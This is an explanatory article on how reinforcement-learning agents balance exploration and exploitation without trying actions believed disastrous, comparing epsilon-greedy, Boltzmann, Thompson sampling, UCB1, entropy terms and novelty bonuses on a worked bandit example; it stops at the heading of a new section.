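# Exploration and exploitation on one utility scale: how a learning agent can explore without trying actions it believes disastrous

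## Why exploratory moves can pick an action the agent believes is disastrous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns what to do by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent picks one of the *actions* open to it, and its environment returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well that step went. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to find out from the rewards. It aims for the largest total reward over the whole run, so a poor reward now can be worth accepting for better ones later.

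The agent chooses by comparing *action values*, also known as Q-values. The value of an action is the total future reward expected if the agent takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. How far ahead rewards are counted depends on the *horizon*, the number of later steps over which the agent can use what it learns. Some problems fix that number. Others use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. This is roughly equivalent to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

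Many simple agents store only these estimates and correct them as rewards come in. An agent that can judge an action disastrous before trying it also needs a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over what its actions would bring. It holds this belief from the start and updates it as it observes results.

An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest action value, and explores when it takes another one in order to learn. It needs to do both, because good estimates come only from repeated tries. An agent that always exploits can keep repeating a mediocre action and never try a better one whose current estimate is lower. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives this failure as the basic reason to explore. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a very simple example. A forager at one end of a line of sites receives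 a reward of 1 per step, and a larger reward lies undiscovered at the other end. If the forager never explores, it stays on the small reward indefinitely.

*Regret*, the usual measure of what such an agent gives up, is the reward it loses compared with always taking the action that is actually best. Some regret is worth accepting. Wolfe and Plotkin found that a forager did best by never exploring when the far reward was 2.5 and ten sites away, because the walk would lose it more reward than the discovery would gain. When they raised the far reward to 5, or moved it to five sites away, some exploration was better.

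In that model, a forager loses only time by exploring, because it can always walk back. Many environments also contain *traps*, which are situations that permanently lower the reward the agent can obtain because no action leads back out.

### The epsilon-greedy rule

The simplest cure for an agent that only exploits is an *exploration step*, a move made by a separate rule, usually at random, instead of by comparing action values. In the most common version, the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Write |A| for the number of actions available. The probability of taking action *a*, in the form that *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is then

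$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \epsilon + \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest estimated action value} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probability of choosing each action that does not look best depends only on ε and the number of actions, not on the agent's estimates, its beliefs or what happened last time. An action that looks slightly worse than the best one is therefore as likely to be chosen as one that looks ruinous.

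The version in *Learning to Play* (2026) excludes the action the agent rates best from the random draw. Each other action therefore has probability ε/(|A| − 1), so a disastrous one is somewhat more likely to be picked than under the formula above.

The rule is crude but has a good record. Wolfe and Plotkin point to earlier comparisons in which it often matched or beat more elaborate algorithms, and it needs almost no computation. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, includes it in the code for a deep Q-network, the neural-network method that first became famous for playing Atari video games. But a bad random move makes a forager on a line lose only a few steps, and a game-playing program lose only a game. So the rule's record is weak evidence about environments where one bad move does more harm than all the good moves can make up for.

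### Safe, Mild and Feared

For example, suppose an agent faces the same three actions at every step, a set-up that researchers call a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each action always gives the same reward, so the agent can learn that reward by trying the action once. At the start, the agent knows only one of the three rewards.

| Action | What the agent believes at the start | Expected reward per step | Chance per step under epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
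|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pays 10 for certain | 10 | 28 in 30 |
| Mild | Pays a fixed amount, normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 5 | 8 | 1 in 30 |
| Feared | Pays −1,000 each time (probability 0.99) or 100 each time (probability 0.01) | −989 | 1 in 30 |

The example has two versions. In the reversible version, the run continues after a loss, and the agent can return to Safe at the next step. In the irreversible version, Feared is a trap because a bad result ends the run, so the agent loses 1,000 and collects nothing afterwards.

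An agent that only exploits takes Safe on every step and learns nothing, even though it believes there is a 34% chance that Mild gives a reward above 10. If Mild in fact gives 15, the agent's regret is 5 per step throughout the run. So it has good reason to try Mild at least once.

Epsilon-greedy makes the agent try Feared as often as Mild. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, the agent has a 0.1/3, or one in 30, chance of taking Mild on each step, and the same chance of taking Feared. The probability that it never takes Feared in a hundred steps is (29/30)^100, or about 3.4%, so it has about a 97% chance of taking Feared at least once.

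Even after one bad result, when the agent knows for certain that Feared yields −1,000 every time, it still has a one in 30 chance of taking Feared on the next step. Suppose that Feared is bad and Mild yields 8. Over a hundred steps in the reversible version, the agent takes Feared 3.3 times on average, and its expected total is about −2,370. Taking Safe every time would have yielded 1,000. In the irreversible version, the first bad try ends the run, and half of all runs are over by step 21.

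Making ε smaller mostly delays the problem. At ε = 0.01, the chance of taking Feared falls to 28% within a hundred steps but is 96% within a thousand, and the agent waits 300 steps on average before it first tries Mild. Designers also often let ε shrink as the agent gains experience. If ε is 1/*t* at step *t*, the agent still has an 84% chance of taking Feared within the first hundred steps, and over an unlimited run it is certain to do so eventually. If ε shrinks faster, there can be some chance that the agent never tries Feared, but there is exactly the same chance that it never tries Mild. Because ε affects both actions equally, no value of ε lets the agent explore Mild, which is worth trying, without also risking Feared, which is not.

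Another fix is to keep choosing at random but from a shorter list of actions. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), which still treats epsilon-greedy as a standard choice, has the agent explore at random only among actions already classed as safe. This works when someone can supply the classification. The theoretical paper *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies the fundamental obstacle to safe exploration, which is that the agent must learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. If one of two actions has an unbounded upside, the other has an unbounded downside, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no rule for choosing between them can protect the agent, so it needs information from a source other than trying them.

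The agent in the example has such information. Its beliefs distinguish sharply between Mild and Feared before it has tried either, but epsilon-greedy doesn't use this information.

### Appel's case against exploration steps

Alex Appel argues in the essay *Musings on Exploration* that a separate exploration step is a mistake in principle. The essay is about decision theory, in particular formal models of agents that can reason about their own behaviour. Theorists had added exploration steps to these models because an agent that is certain it will not take some action can hold arbitrarily bad guesses about what the action would bring, and nothing will ever correct them.

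*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a problem for agents that estimate the result of an action by conditioning on taking it. Such an agent must divide by the probability that it takes the action, and if that probability is zero, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. In the paper's example, an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill can take the five because it has a formally valid proof that taking the ten would bring it nothing. To prevent this, theorists make the agent take every action with some small probability.

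Appel's main objection is that in a world with irreversible traps, an agent that never stops exploring is guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. The essay lists three actions that nobody should try at random: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. In each case the agent can have excellent reasons to expect the result before it acts, and it may have no chance to use what it learns. The argument applies to any rule that keeps the probability of every action above some fixed positive level, however low. A theorem about agents that try everything, covered in the discussion of irreversible disasters, generalizes the argument.

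Appel also objects that exploration steps interrupt the agent's usual way of deciding, which is to maximize expected utility (the general term for what reward measures here). In the running example, the agent can calculate from its own belief how much expected reward this loses. Ignoring the value of anything it might learn, a random move on one step in ten lowers its expected reward by about 33 per step, more than three times the reward for Safe.

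Appel therefore predicts that an agent able to modify itself would remove its exploration step as it grew more capable. The essay illustrates this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that distribution. By that measure, AIXI does better than a version of AIXI with random moves added. For such an agent the argument is nearly true by definition, since AIXI's calculation already counts the value of what it would learn from an action.

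A less ideal agent, whose action values ignore the value of learning, would also remove its exploration step, because every random move would count as a pure loss. It would then always take Safe, despite a one-in-three chance that Mild was better. So the fact that an agent would remove the step does not show that the step was useless to it.

A commenter on the essay doubted the prediction, arguing that an agent will keep its exploration steps if they are useful and it can recognize this. Some agents may even need the steps to reason about alternatives at all, and could see that they would lose this ability without them. Demski and Garrabrant give this some support by observing that exploration may be the only source of data about certain actions. But they do not consider forced exploration a full solution, because the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which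 may differ from what happens when it takes the action regularly. Their example is an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A theft that happens only as a rare random move might go unpunished, so an agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile, even though a settled policy of stealing would lose it the job.

Another reply was that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration steps of similar but simpler agents, so that few agents would suffer disasters themselves. Appel answered that under the standard formulation, each agent keeps exploring forever, and learning from others would not make it explore any less.

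Appel also sets aside a popular argument on the same side, based on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an exploration step. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing as the bridge blows up is worth 0. An agent that initially underestimates the value of crossing will cross only at random, see the bridge explode every time, and settle on staying put. Appel considers the argument unfair because one can design a similar troll against almost any method of exploring. Even if the agent scores each action by its expected reward plus the future reward from what it would learn, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the value of that learning exceeds some threshold. Using a single score for every action therefore doesn't protect an agent from an environment that reacts to its reasons for acting.

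Appel's strongest objection seems to be the one about traps, because it doesn't assume anything about what an agent would do to its own code. Appel proposes replacing the exploration step with a rule that the agent should explore when it believes the action won't lead into an irreversible trap and expects what it learns to make up for the temporary loss before the horizon ends. Appel admits one drawback, which is that such an agent may never test a mistaken belief that an action is disastrous.

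### Five tests for a combined score

Appel's proposal in effect gives each action a *combined score*, which is the reward the agent expects from the action plus the value of what it would learn by taking it. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so it needs no separate rule for exploring. There are many ways to compute such a score, and they go wrong in different places, which five questions can help identify.

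1. Is the score in units of reward? Feared has an expected reward of −989. Whether three bits of information could make up for that has no answer until someone fixes an *exchange rate*, the factor that converts a measure of novelty or information into reward, and a badly chosen rate can make any action look attractive.

2. Does it ignore information that would change no choice? Once the agent knows that Feared brings a large loss, finding out whether the loss is 1,000 or 1,100 may be news, but the agent will take Safe or Mild either way. A good score gives such news no weight.

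3. Does it count the size of a loss? If Feared threatened a loss of a million instead of a thousand, with the same probabilities, its score should drop a long way. Under epsilon-greedy the agent would still take it once in 30 steps.

4. Does it grow with the chances to reuse what the agent learns? The discovery that Mild pays 15 is worth 5 if one step remains and 500 if a hundred remain. On the last step of a run it is worth nothing, and there the score should equal the expected reward.

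5. Does it allow for losses that cannot be undone? A bad result from Feared costs 1,000 at once in both versions of the example. In the irreversible version, on the first of a hundred steps, it also costs the agent the 990 that it could have collected from Safe on the other 99, and a score built only from the immediate payments would be the same in both.

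## Random choice weighted by estimated value or by the chance of being best

Two long-established rules let an agent choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its beliefs. Boltzmann exploration weights each action by its estimated value, and Thompson sampling weights each action by the probability that it is the best one available.

### Boltzmann exploration

In Boltzmann exploration, or softmax choice, the agent takes action *a* with probability

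$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

where Q(*a*) is the estimated action value and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As the temperature falls towards zero, the agent comes to take the best-looking action every time, and as it rises without limit, all actions become equally likely. In between, an action whose value is one temperature below the best is about 37% as likely as the best, and the odds shrink by the same factor with each further step of that size.

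In the running example the estimates are the expected rewards of 10, 8 and −989. On the first step they give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Safe | Mild | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% | about 1 in 10^217 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | about 1 in 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 42% | 16% |

At a temperature of 2, the agent tries Mild within a few steps and practically never takes Feared. No value of ε could achieve both. The formula also makes an action less likely as its potential loss grows. If taking Feared risked a loss of a million, its expected reward would be about −990,000, and the agent would practically never take it even at a temperature of 1,000.

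The right temperature is hard to know. A value of 2 suits the example because the two sensible actions differ by 2. A designer who knows only that rewards run from −1,000 to 100 might well start the temperature near 1,000 and lower it from there. An agent that spends only its first ten steps at that temperature has an 82% chance of taking Feared. There can also be reasons to keep the temperature high. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes the method as widespread and proves that the agent's choice probabilities converge if the temperature is high enough, even when its model of the rewards is wrong.

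A deeper fault is that the formula uses only averages. At a temperature of 2, the agent chooses Mild on 27% of steps whether its standard deviation for Mild is 0, 5 or 50. Once the agent has tried Mild and found that it yields exactly 8, the agent has nothing left to learn about Mild but still chooses it at the same rate, losing about 54 over a hundred steps.

The same fault can keep an agent from an action that it should try. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) give an example in which one action has an unknown reward, either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. A second action always gives 1, and all the others give slightly less than 1. If the run is more than a few steps long, the agent should try the unknown action at once, because compared with the second action, a bad result loses only 3 on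 one step, while a good result gains 1 on every step. But the unknown action has an expected reward of 0, so a Boltzmann agent gives it less probability than each of the many known actions. With a hundred actions and a temperature of 1, the agent takes the unknown action about once in 270 steps.

### Why cooling the agent does not solve the problem

Designers usually lower the temperature as the agent learns. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) asked whether any such schedule keeps regret close to the lowest achievable level, which grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They studied bandit problems in which each action's reward varies randomly around a fixed average, which the agent estimates from its own tries.

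The paper's first result limits how slowly the agent can lower the temperature. If two actions' averages differ by Δ, the temperature at step *t* must fall roughly as fast as Δ/log *t*, or the agent will take the worse action too often. This holds even if the agent knows both averages exactly.

The second result limits how fast the temperature can fall. Suppose one action always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise 0, so the second action is better on average. If the second action pays 0 on its first few tries, its estimated value is 0, and the agent can correct this only by trying it again. If the temperature has been below 1/(2 log *t*) from the start, the chance of another try shrinks so quickly that, with some fixed probability, the agent never tries it again, however long the run. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of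 steps. Since Δ is less than 1/2 in this problem, a temperature that falls fast enough to satisfy the first result will eventually fall faster than the second result allows.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that no steadily falling temperature is near-optimal in general. They found a schedule that works, which holds the temperature at 1 for a set period before cooling, but a designer must know Δ and the length of the run in advance to set it. They consider the standard rule no better than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low when the designer doesn't know these values.

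They attribute the failure to Boltzmann exploration ignoring how uncertain each estimate is, and their repaired rule accounts for that uncertainty. Boltzmann exploration is mathematically the same as adding a random number to each estimate and taking the action with the highest total, where the random numbers all come from the same bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The repaired rule shrinks an action's random number in proportion to 1/√*N* after the agent has tried that action *N* times. In a simulation with ten actions and a million steps, the researchers set the first 5,000 rewards of the best action to zero. Every standard version of Boltzmann exploration then failed to identify the best action, while the repaired rule still performed well.

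This repair would not stop the agent from trying Feared. For an untried action, 1/√*N* is infinite, so the agent has to try everything at least once before it can use the rule. The number of tries reflects only what the agent has learned from experience and leaves out anything it believed beforehand. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) offers another repair, but its guarantees require at least a small amount of pure exploration, which would also eventually lead the agent to try Feared. Both papers judge a rule by its regret over long runs, a standard by which one terrible early result hardly matters.

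### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses the whole belief instead of its average. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, and other researchers later rediscovered it several times, so it also goes by the names posterior sampling and Q-value sampling. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It draws one possible world at random from its belief, which means one definite reward for each action.
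2. It takes the action that would be best in that world.
3. It observes the result and updates its belief.

The agent therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three actions that each pay either 1 or 0. The agent has tried the first two about a thousand times each and is confident that they pay 1 about 60% and 40% of the time. It has tried the third only a few times, and its estimate is also 40%. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the second action has almost no chance of being the best and the third has a fair chance. A Boltzmann agent would pick the second and third equally often, because their estimated averages are the same.

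In the running example, the agent has a 1% chance of drawing a world in which Feared gives a reward of 100, which makes it the best action. In the other 99% of draws, Feared gives −1,000, and the agent takes Mild if the reward drawn for it is above 10, which happens about a third of the time, and Safe otherwise. So on the first step the agent takes Safe with probability 65%, Mild with probability 34% and Feared with probability 1%.

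With this method, the agent tries Mild after about three steps on average, compared with thirty for epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1. If Mild turns out to yield 8, the agent never takes it again, and if it yields 15, the agent permanently stops taking Safe.

Until the agent tries Feared, its belief about that action stays the same, and so does its 1% chance of taking it on each step. Over a hundred steps, the agent has a 63% chance of trying Feared at least once. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.03 would run the same risk.

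With Thompson sampling, the agent at least never takes Feared again after one bad result. If Feared is bad and Mild yields 8, the agent's expected total over a hundred steps in the reversible version is about 360. That is far better than the −2,370 of epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, but well short of the 1,000 it would have collected by always choosing Safe. In the irreversible version, avoiding repetition doesn't help, and half of all runs are over by step 69.

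### The chance of being best leaves out the stakes

If the possible loss from Feared rises from a thousand to a million, the agent still chooses Feared 1% of the time, because the probability that Feared is the best action doesn't change. But the expected loss from those choices rises from about 10 per step, which is already as much as Safe yields, to about 9,900.

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) makes the corresponding point about gains. It plots an agent's beliefs about two actions in two situations. In each, the second action has a 0.6 probability of being better than the first. In one situation, the second action might yield much more reward than the first, so the agent has more to gain by exploring it, but Thompson sampling takes it 60% of the time in both situations. The paper then proposes a rule that measures such gains in units of reward.

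This omission matters little for an agent whose rewards all lie in a narrow range, since even an action that is probably not the best can't be much worse than the best. That may be why the method does so well in its usual applications, such as choosing which advertisement to display. The example combines a small probability with a large loss, so the two considerations lead to different choices.

For cases that call for caution, Russo and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose only among actions whose expected reward is above some minimum. Any minimum between −989 and 8 would exclude Feared and keep Mild. An excluded action can return if results from similar actions raise the agent's estimate of it. The actions in the example are unrelated, so Feared would stay excluded even if it paid 100. This safeguard does not use the agent's estimates of how likely each action is to be best, and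 someone has to choose the minimum.

Thompson sampling also ignores how long the agent can use what it learns. On the last step of a run, an agent that hasn't tried Mild still chooses it with probability one third. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who will leave the casino before having time to play every machine and would do better to stay with the best of the first few.

They also describe a case in which Thompson sampling explores too little. One of *k* actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one is good. An additional action never gives more than 1/2, but the exact amount reveals the good action. The agent should take this revealing action first. Thompson sampling never takes it, because it isn't the best action in any world the agent could draw. With *k* at 100, the agent instead tries the candidates one by one and needs about 50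 tries on average. So an action's chance of being best can be a poor guide to how much the agent would learn from it, even when no action is dangerous.

### Keeping one guess for a whole trial

In most reinforcement-learning problems, an action changes the situation the agent faces next, and a useful discovery may lie many steps away. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) extended Thompson sampling to such problems. The agent keeps a belief about how each action changes the situation and how much reward it brings. At the start of each trial, it draws one complete hypothesis about the environment from this belief, works out the best plan under that hypothesis, and follows the plan until the trial ends. The method's main attraction is that planning for one hypothesis is much easier than planning for everything the agent might learn.

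Keeping the hypothesis matters because exploration over many steps has to be consistent. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. If the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, it keeps changing direction. With each end twenty steps away, its chance of walking straight to either one is about one in 500,000. If it keeps its first draw, it goes directly to one end and learns where the reward is in a single trial.

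Strens compared the method with others on three small standard problems. In a chain of five states where the best possible total was 3,677 per thousand steps, it collected 3,158 in the first thousand, while Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration collected 1,606. Much of that gap probably comes from planning with a model of the environment, which Q-learning doesn't have. A method that also planned with a model, but explored by a simple rule of thumb, collected 2,855. In a larger maze, the rule-of-thumb method was well ahead at first, with 1,508 against 750, but the two ended up with similar scores. None of the three problems contained a disastrous action.

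If an agent facing Feared commits to each hypothesis for ten steps instead of one, it makes only ten draws in a hundred steps, and its chance of ever taking Feared in that time falls from 63% to about 10%. This helps in the irreversible version, but in the reversible version an agent that sticks to its plan regardless of results takes Feared ten times in a row whenever it chooses it, so the expected damage is at least as large as before.

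### Entropy terms in training

Many current systems, including language models trained to reason, don't choose by comparing action values. They learn a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action directly, and *policy-gradient* training adjusts these probabilities to raise the expected reward. To keep the policy from settling on one action too early, designers often add a term for its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

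$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

For a single choice with known values, the Boltzmann formula with temperature τ gives the policy that maximizes this sum. In the running example at a temperature of 2, always taking Safe scores 10. The Boltzmann mixture scores 10.63, with an expected reward of 9.46 and an entropy of 0.58.

The entropy here measures how random the agent's own behavior is, not how much the agent would learn. So although this looks like a combined score with τ as the exchange rate, it gives no credit for information. A random choice between two actions earns the same entropy whether the agent knows both perfectly or has never tried either. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes this criticism of all maximum-entropy methods, and adds that agents built on them can take exponentially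 long to solve even small problems.

A language model acts by choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer. Without an entropy term or something similar, entropy usually falls quickly in training. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. Training makes a token likelier when it leads to a better result than average, which narrows the distribution if the token was already likely and widens it if the token was unlikely. A model that starts out fairly good at a task succeeds mostly with its likely tokens, so on balance entropy falls.

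In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted this trade-off between performance *R* and entropy *H* with the formula *R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*. A model gains performance by losing entropy, and reaches a predictable ceiling of *b* − *a* when none is left. To slow this loss, they restricted updates on the tokens that contribute most to it. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, a training library, their method beat a standard one by 2.0% on average for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4% for one with 32 billion.

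Petrenko and colleagues found that models which kept more entropy throughout training scored higher on tests, while differences in entropy in the last few steps hardly mattered. This fits the idea that entropy helps by allowing exploration during training. Some of the entropy collapse came from rounding. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits, which made it harder for training to raise the probability of unlikely tokens.

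Simply adding the entropy term is risky when there are so many actions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a language model for mathematics with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, it was choosing tokens almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary and its answers had become meaningless. This didn't happen with a coefficient of 0.001.

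In the running example, the risk of choosing a bad action grows with the number of actions that look bad. At a temperature of 100, the agent has only a one in 43,000 chance of choosing Feared if it is the only such action. With 100,000 actions that all look as bad as Feared, the agent would take one of them about 70% of the time. *PAEC* (2026) likewise warns that a uniform entropy bonus can move probability to low-confidence tokens.

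The remedies again use the model's own estimates to decide what is worth trying. Jiang and colleagues computed entropy only over the most probable tokens, and only at the positions where the model was most uncertain. They also aimed to keep entropy at its initial level instead of maximizing it. Their model averaged 54.6% on five mathematics benchmarks when scored on the majority answer from several attempts, compared with 49.2% with the plain entropy term and 48.7% with none. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) provides some evidence for choosing uncertain positions, since it found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when models were checking their own work.

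Such a filter works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well the further its entropy collapses. A model with collapsed entropy may give almost no probability to a token it ought to try, and the filter would then exclude that token.

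## Adding an exploration bonus to the expected reward

Instead of leaving exploration to chance, an agent can raise the score of any action it has rarely tried. The most common combined score is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + \kappa\,B(a)$$

where Q(*a*) is the estimated action value, B(*a*) is a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with *a*, and κ is a weight. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the agent treats a little-known action as better than its estimate. If the action is good, the agent has found something useful. If it is bad, the result lowers its score and the agent moves on. This works well as long as the agent can afford to be wrong.

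### The upper confidence bound rule

The best-known rule of this type is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derived for bandit problems with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has tried an action *n* times. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the chance that the average of those *n* results falls short of the action's true average by *c* or more is at most e^(−2*nc*²). UCB1 keeps this chance down to *t*^(−4) at step *t*. Solving e^(−2*nc*²) = *t*^(−4) for *c* gives the bonus, so the score is

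$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where the first term is the average reward from action *a* so far. As with the repaired Boltzmann rule, the agent has to take every action once before it can use the formula.

The rule's guarantee follows in a few lines. Suppose an action's true average is below the best by a gap Δ. The agent takes it only if the best action has been unlucky by more than its bonus, the worse action has been lucky by more than its bonus, or Δ is less than twice the worse action's bonus. Bad or good luck on that scale is so rare that it adds only a constant number of mistakes on average, however long the run. The remaining possibility ends once the agent has tried the action 8 ln *t*/Δ² times. The expected number of tries after *t* steps is therefore at most

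$$\frac{8\ln t}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the designer doesn't need to know the gaps in advance.

Auer and colleagues also ran simulations on seven problems with rewards of 0 or 1. An epsilon-greedy rule with a shrinking ε was almost always best when they tuned it well, but got much worse when they didn't. A variant of UCB1 that estimates how much each action's reward varies did about as well in most cases without tuning, although they could not prove a guarantee for it.

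### Why a wide range of rewards makes optimism dangerous

If rewards span a range *R* instead of 1, the bound becomes e^(−2*nc*²/*R*²), and the bonus must be *R* times as large to keep the guarantee. Suppose an action yields 100 half the time and −50 otherwise. Its average is 25, which is better than Safe's 10. But if the first result is −50 and the bonus is still scaled for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent will not try the action again for more than 10^780 steps.

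In the running example, rewards run from −1,000 to 100, so *R* is 1,100. Suppose that Feared is bad and Mild yields 8. After 1,000 steps, 2 ln *t* is 13.8, its square root is 3.72, and the bonus for an action with *n* tries is about 4,089/√*n*. The scores are then as follows:

| Action | Tries | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 499 | 10 | 183 | 193 |
| Mild | 489 | 8 | 185 | 193 |
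| Feared | 12 | −1,000 | 1,180 | 180 |

With only 11 tries, Feared would have a bonus of 1,233 and a score of 233, so the agent would take it again. It therefore takes Feared 12 times in the first 1,000 steps. Five of those tries come in the first 100 steps, and the agent's total by then is about −4,140, which is worse than epsilon-greedy's −2,370.

UCB1 repeats the mistake because it allows for rewards that vary from try to try, so a single loss of 1,000 could be bad luck. The variant that estimates each action's variation needs less evidence, and takes Feared twice in the first 1,000 steps. But both rules take every action once at the start, so in the irreversible version the run has a 99% chance of ending by the third step.

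The wide range also makes the agent slow to learn about the harmless actions, because one terrible outcome inflates the bonus of every action. After 1,000 steps, the agent still takes Safe and Mild almost equally often. Since they differ by only 2, the guarantee doesn't usefully limit how often it takes Mild until the run is about 42 million steps long.

*Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014) recommends basing each action's bonus on that action's own range, because the rule performs worse when the range is overestimated. In the example, Safe would then get no bonus and Mild a small one, but Feared would keep its large bonus. The agent would therefore take Feared 17 times instead of 12.

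A designer may not know the range of rewards at all. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, proved that no rule can then achieve logarithmic regret on each particular problem and also keep worst-case regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Simple rules can do both when the range is known. The difficulty comes mainly from the upper end, because an action that looks poor might occasionally give an enormous reward that the agent hasn't yet seen. Hadiji and Stoltz point to earlier work that achieved logarithmic regret with a known maximum and no minimum. So an optimistic agent mainly needs to know the largest possible reward, and UCB1 depends on the size of the worst loss only because its inequality uses the full width of the range.

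### A bonus based on the agent's belief

Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is slow or costly to evaluate, using few samples, bases the bonus on the agent's beliefs instead of a count of tries. It scores each option by its expected value plus κ times a measure of the agent's uncertainty about that value.

If that measure is the standard deviation, Safe scores 10, Mild scores 8 + 5κ and Feared scores −989 + 109κ. When κ is between 0.4 and 9.1, the agent tries Mild once, keeps whichever of Safe and Mild is better, and never takes Feared. This depends on a sound belief and a sensible κ. The agents in the best-known experiments with exploration bonuses have no such belief and no obvious way to set κ.

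### Bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the action values or choose the actions, designers usually add the bonus to the reward itself. The agent then receives *e* + *λi* at each step, where *e* is the *extrinsic* reward from the task, *i* is an *intrinsic* reward for novelty and *λ* is the weight. As a result, the agent learns to seek distant novelty just as it would seek distant reward.

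The simplest intrinsic reward is 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to the current state. Counting fails when the agent sees images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count computed from a model of how likely each observation is. An image that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if it is new.

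Another approach is to reward the agent for its own prediction errors, since a network usually predicts badly on inputs unlike those it has learned from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent encounters. The second network's error is the intrinsic reward, which is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar.

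Burda and colleagues tested RND on Atari games with very sparse rewards, against the same learning algorithm with no bonus and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. Their average final scores on four of the games were:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-observation bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
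| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a building full of locked doors and deadly obstacles. An agent that received only the intrinsic reward, without the game's points, found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

These results do not carry over to every game or learning algorithm. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm. It found no significant improvement on the hard games, and the bonuses sometimes did worse than epsilon-greedy on easy ones.

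### Agents held by noise

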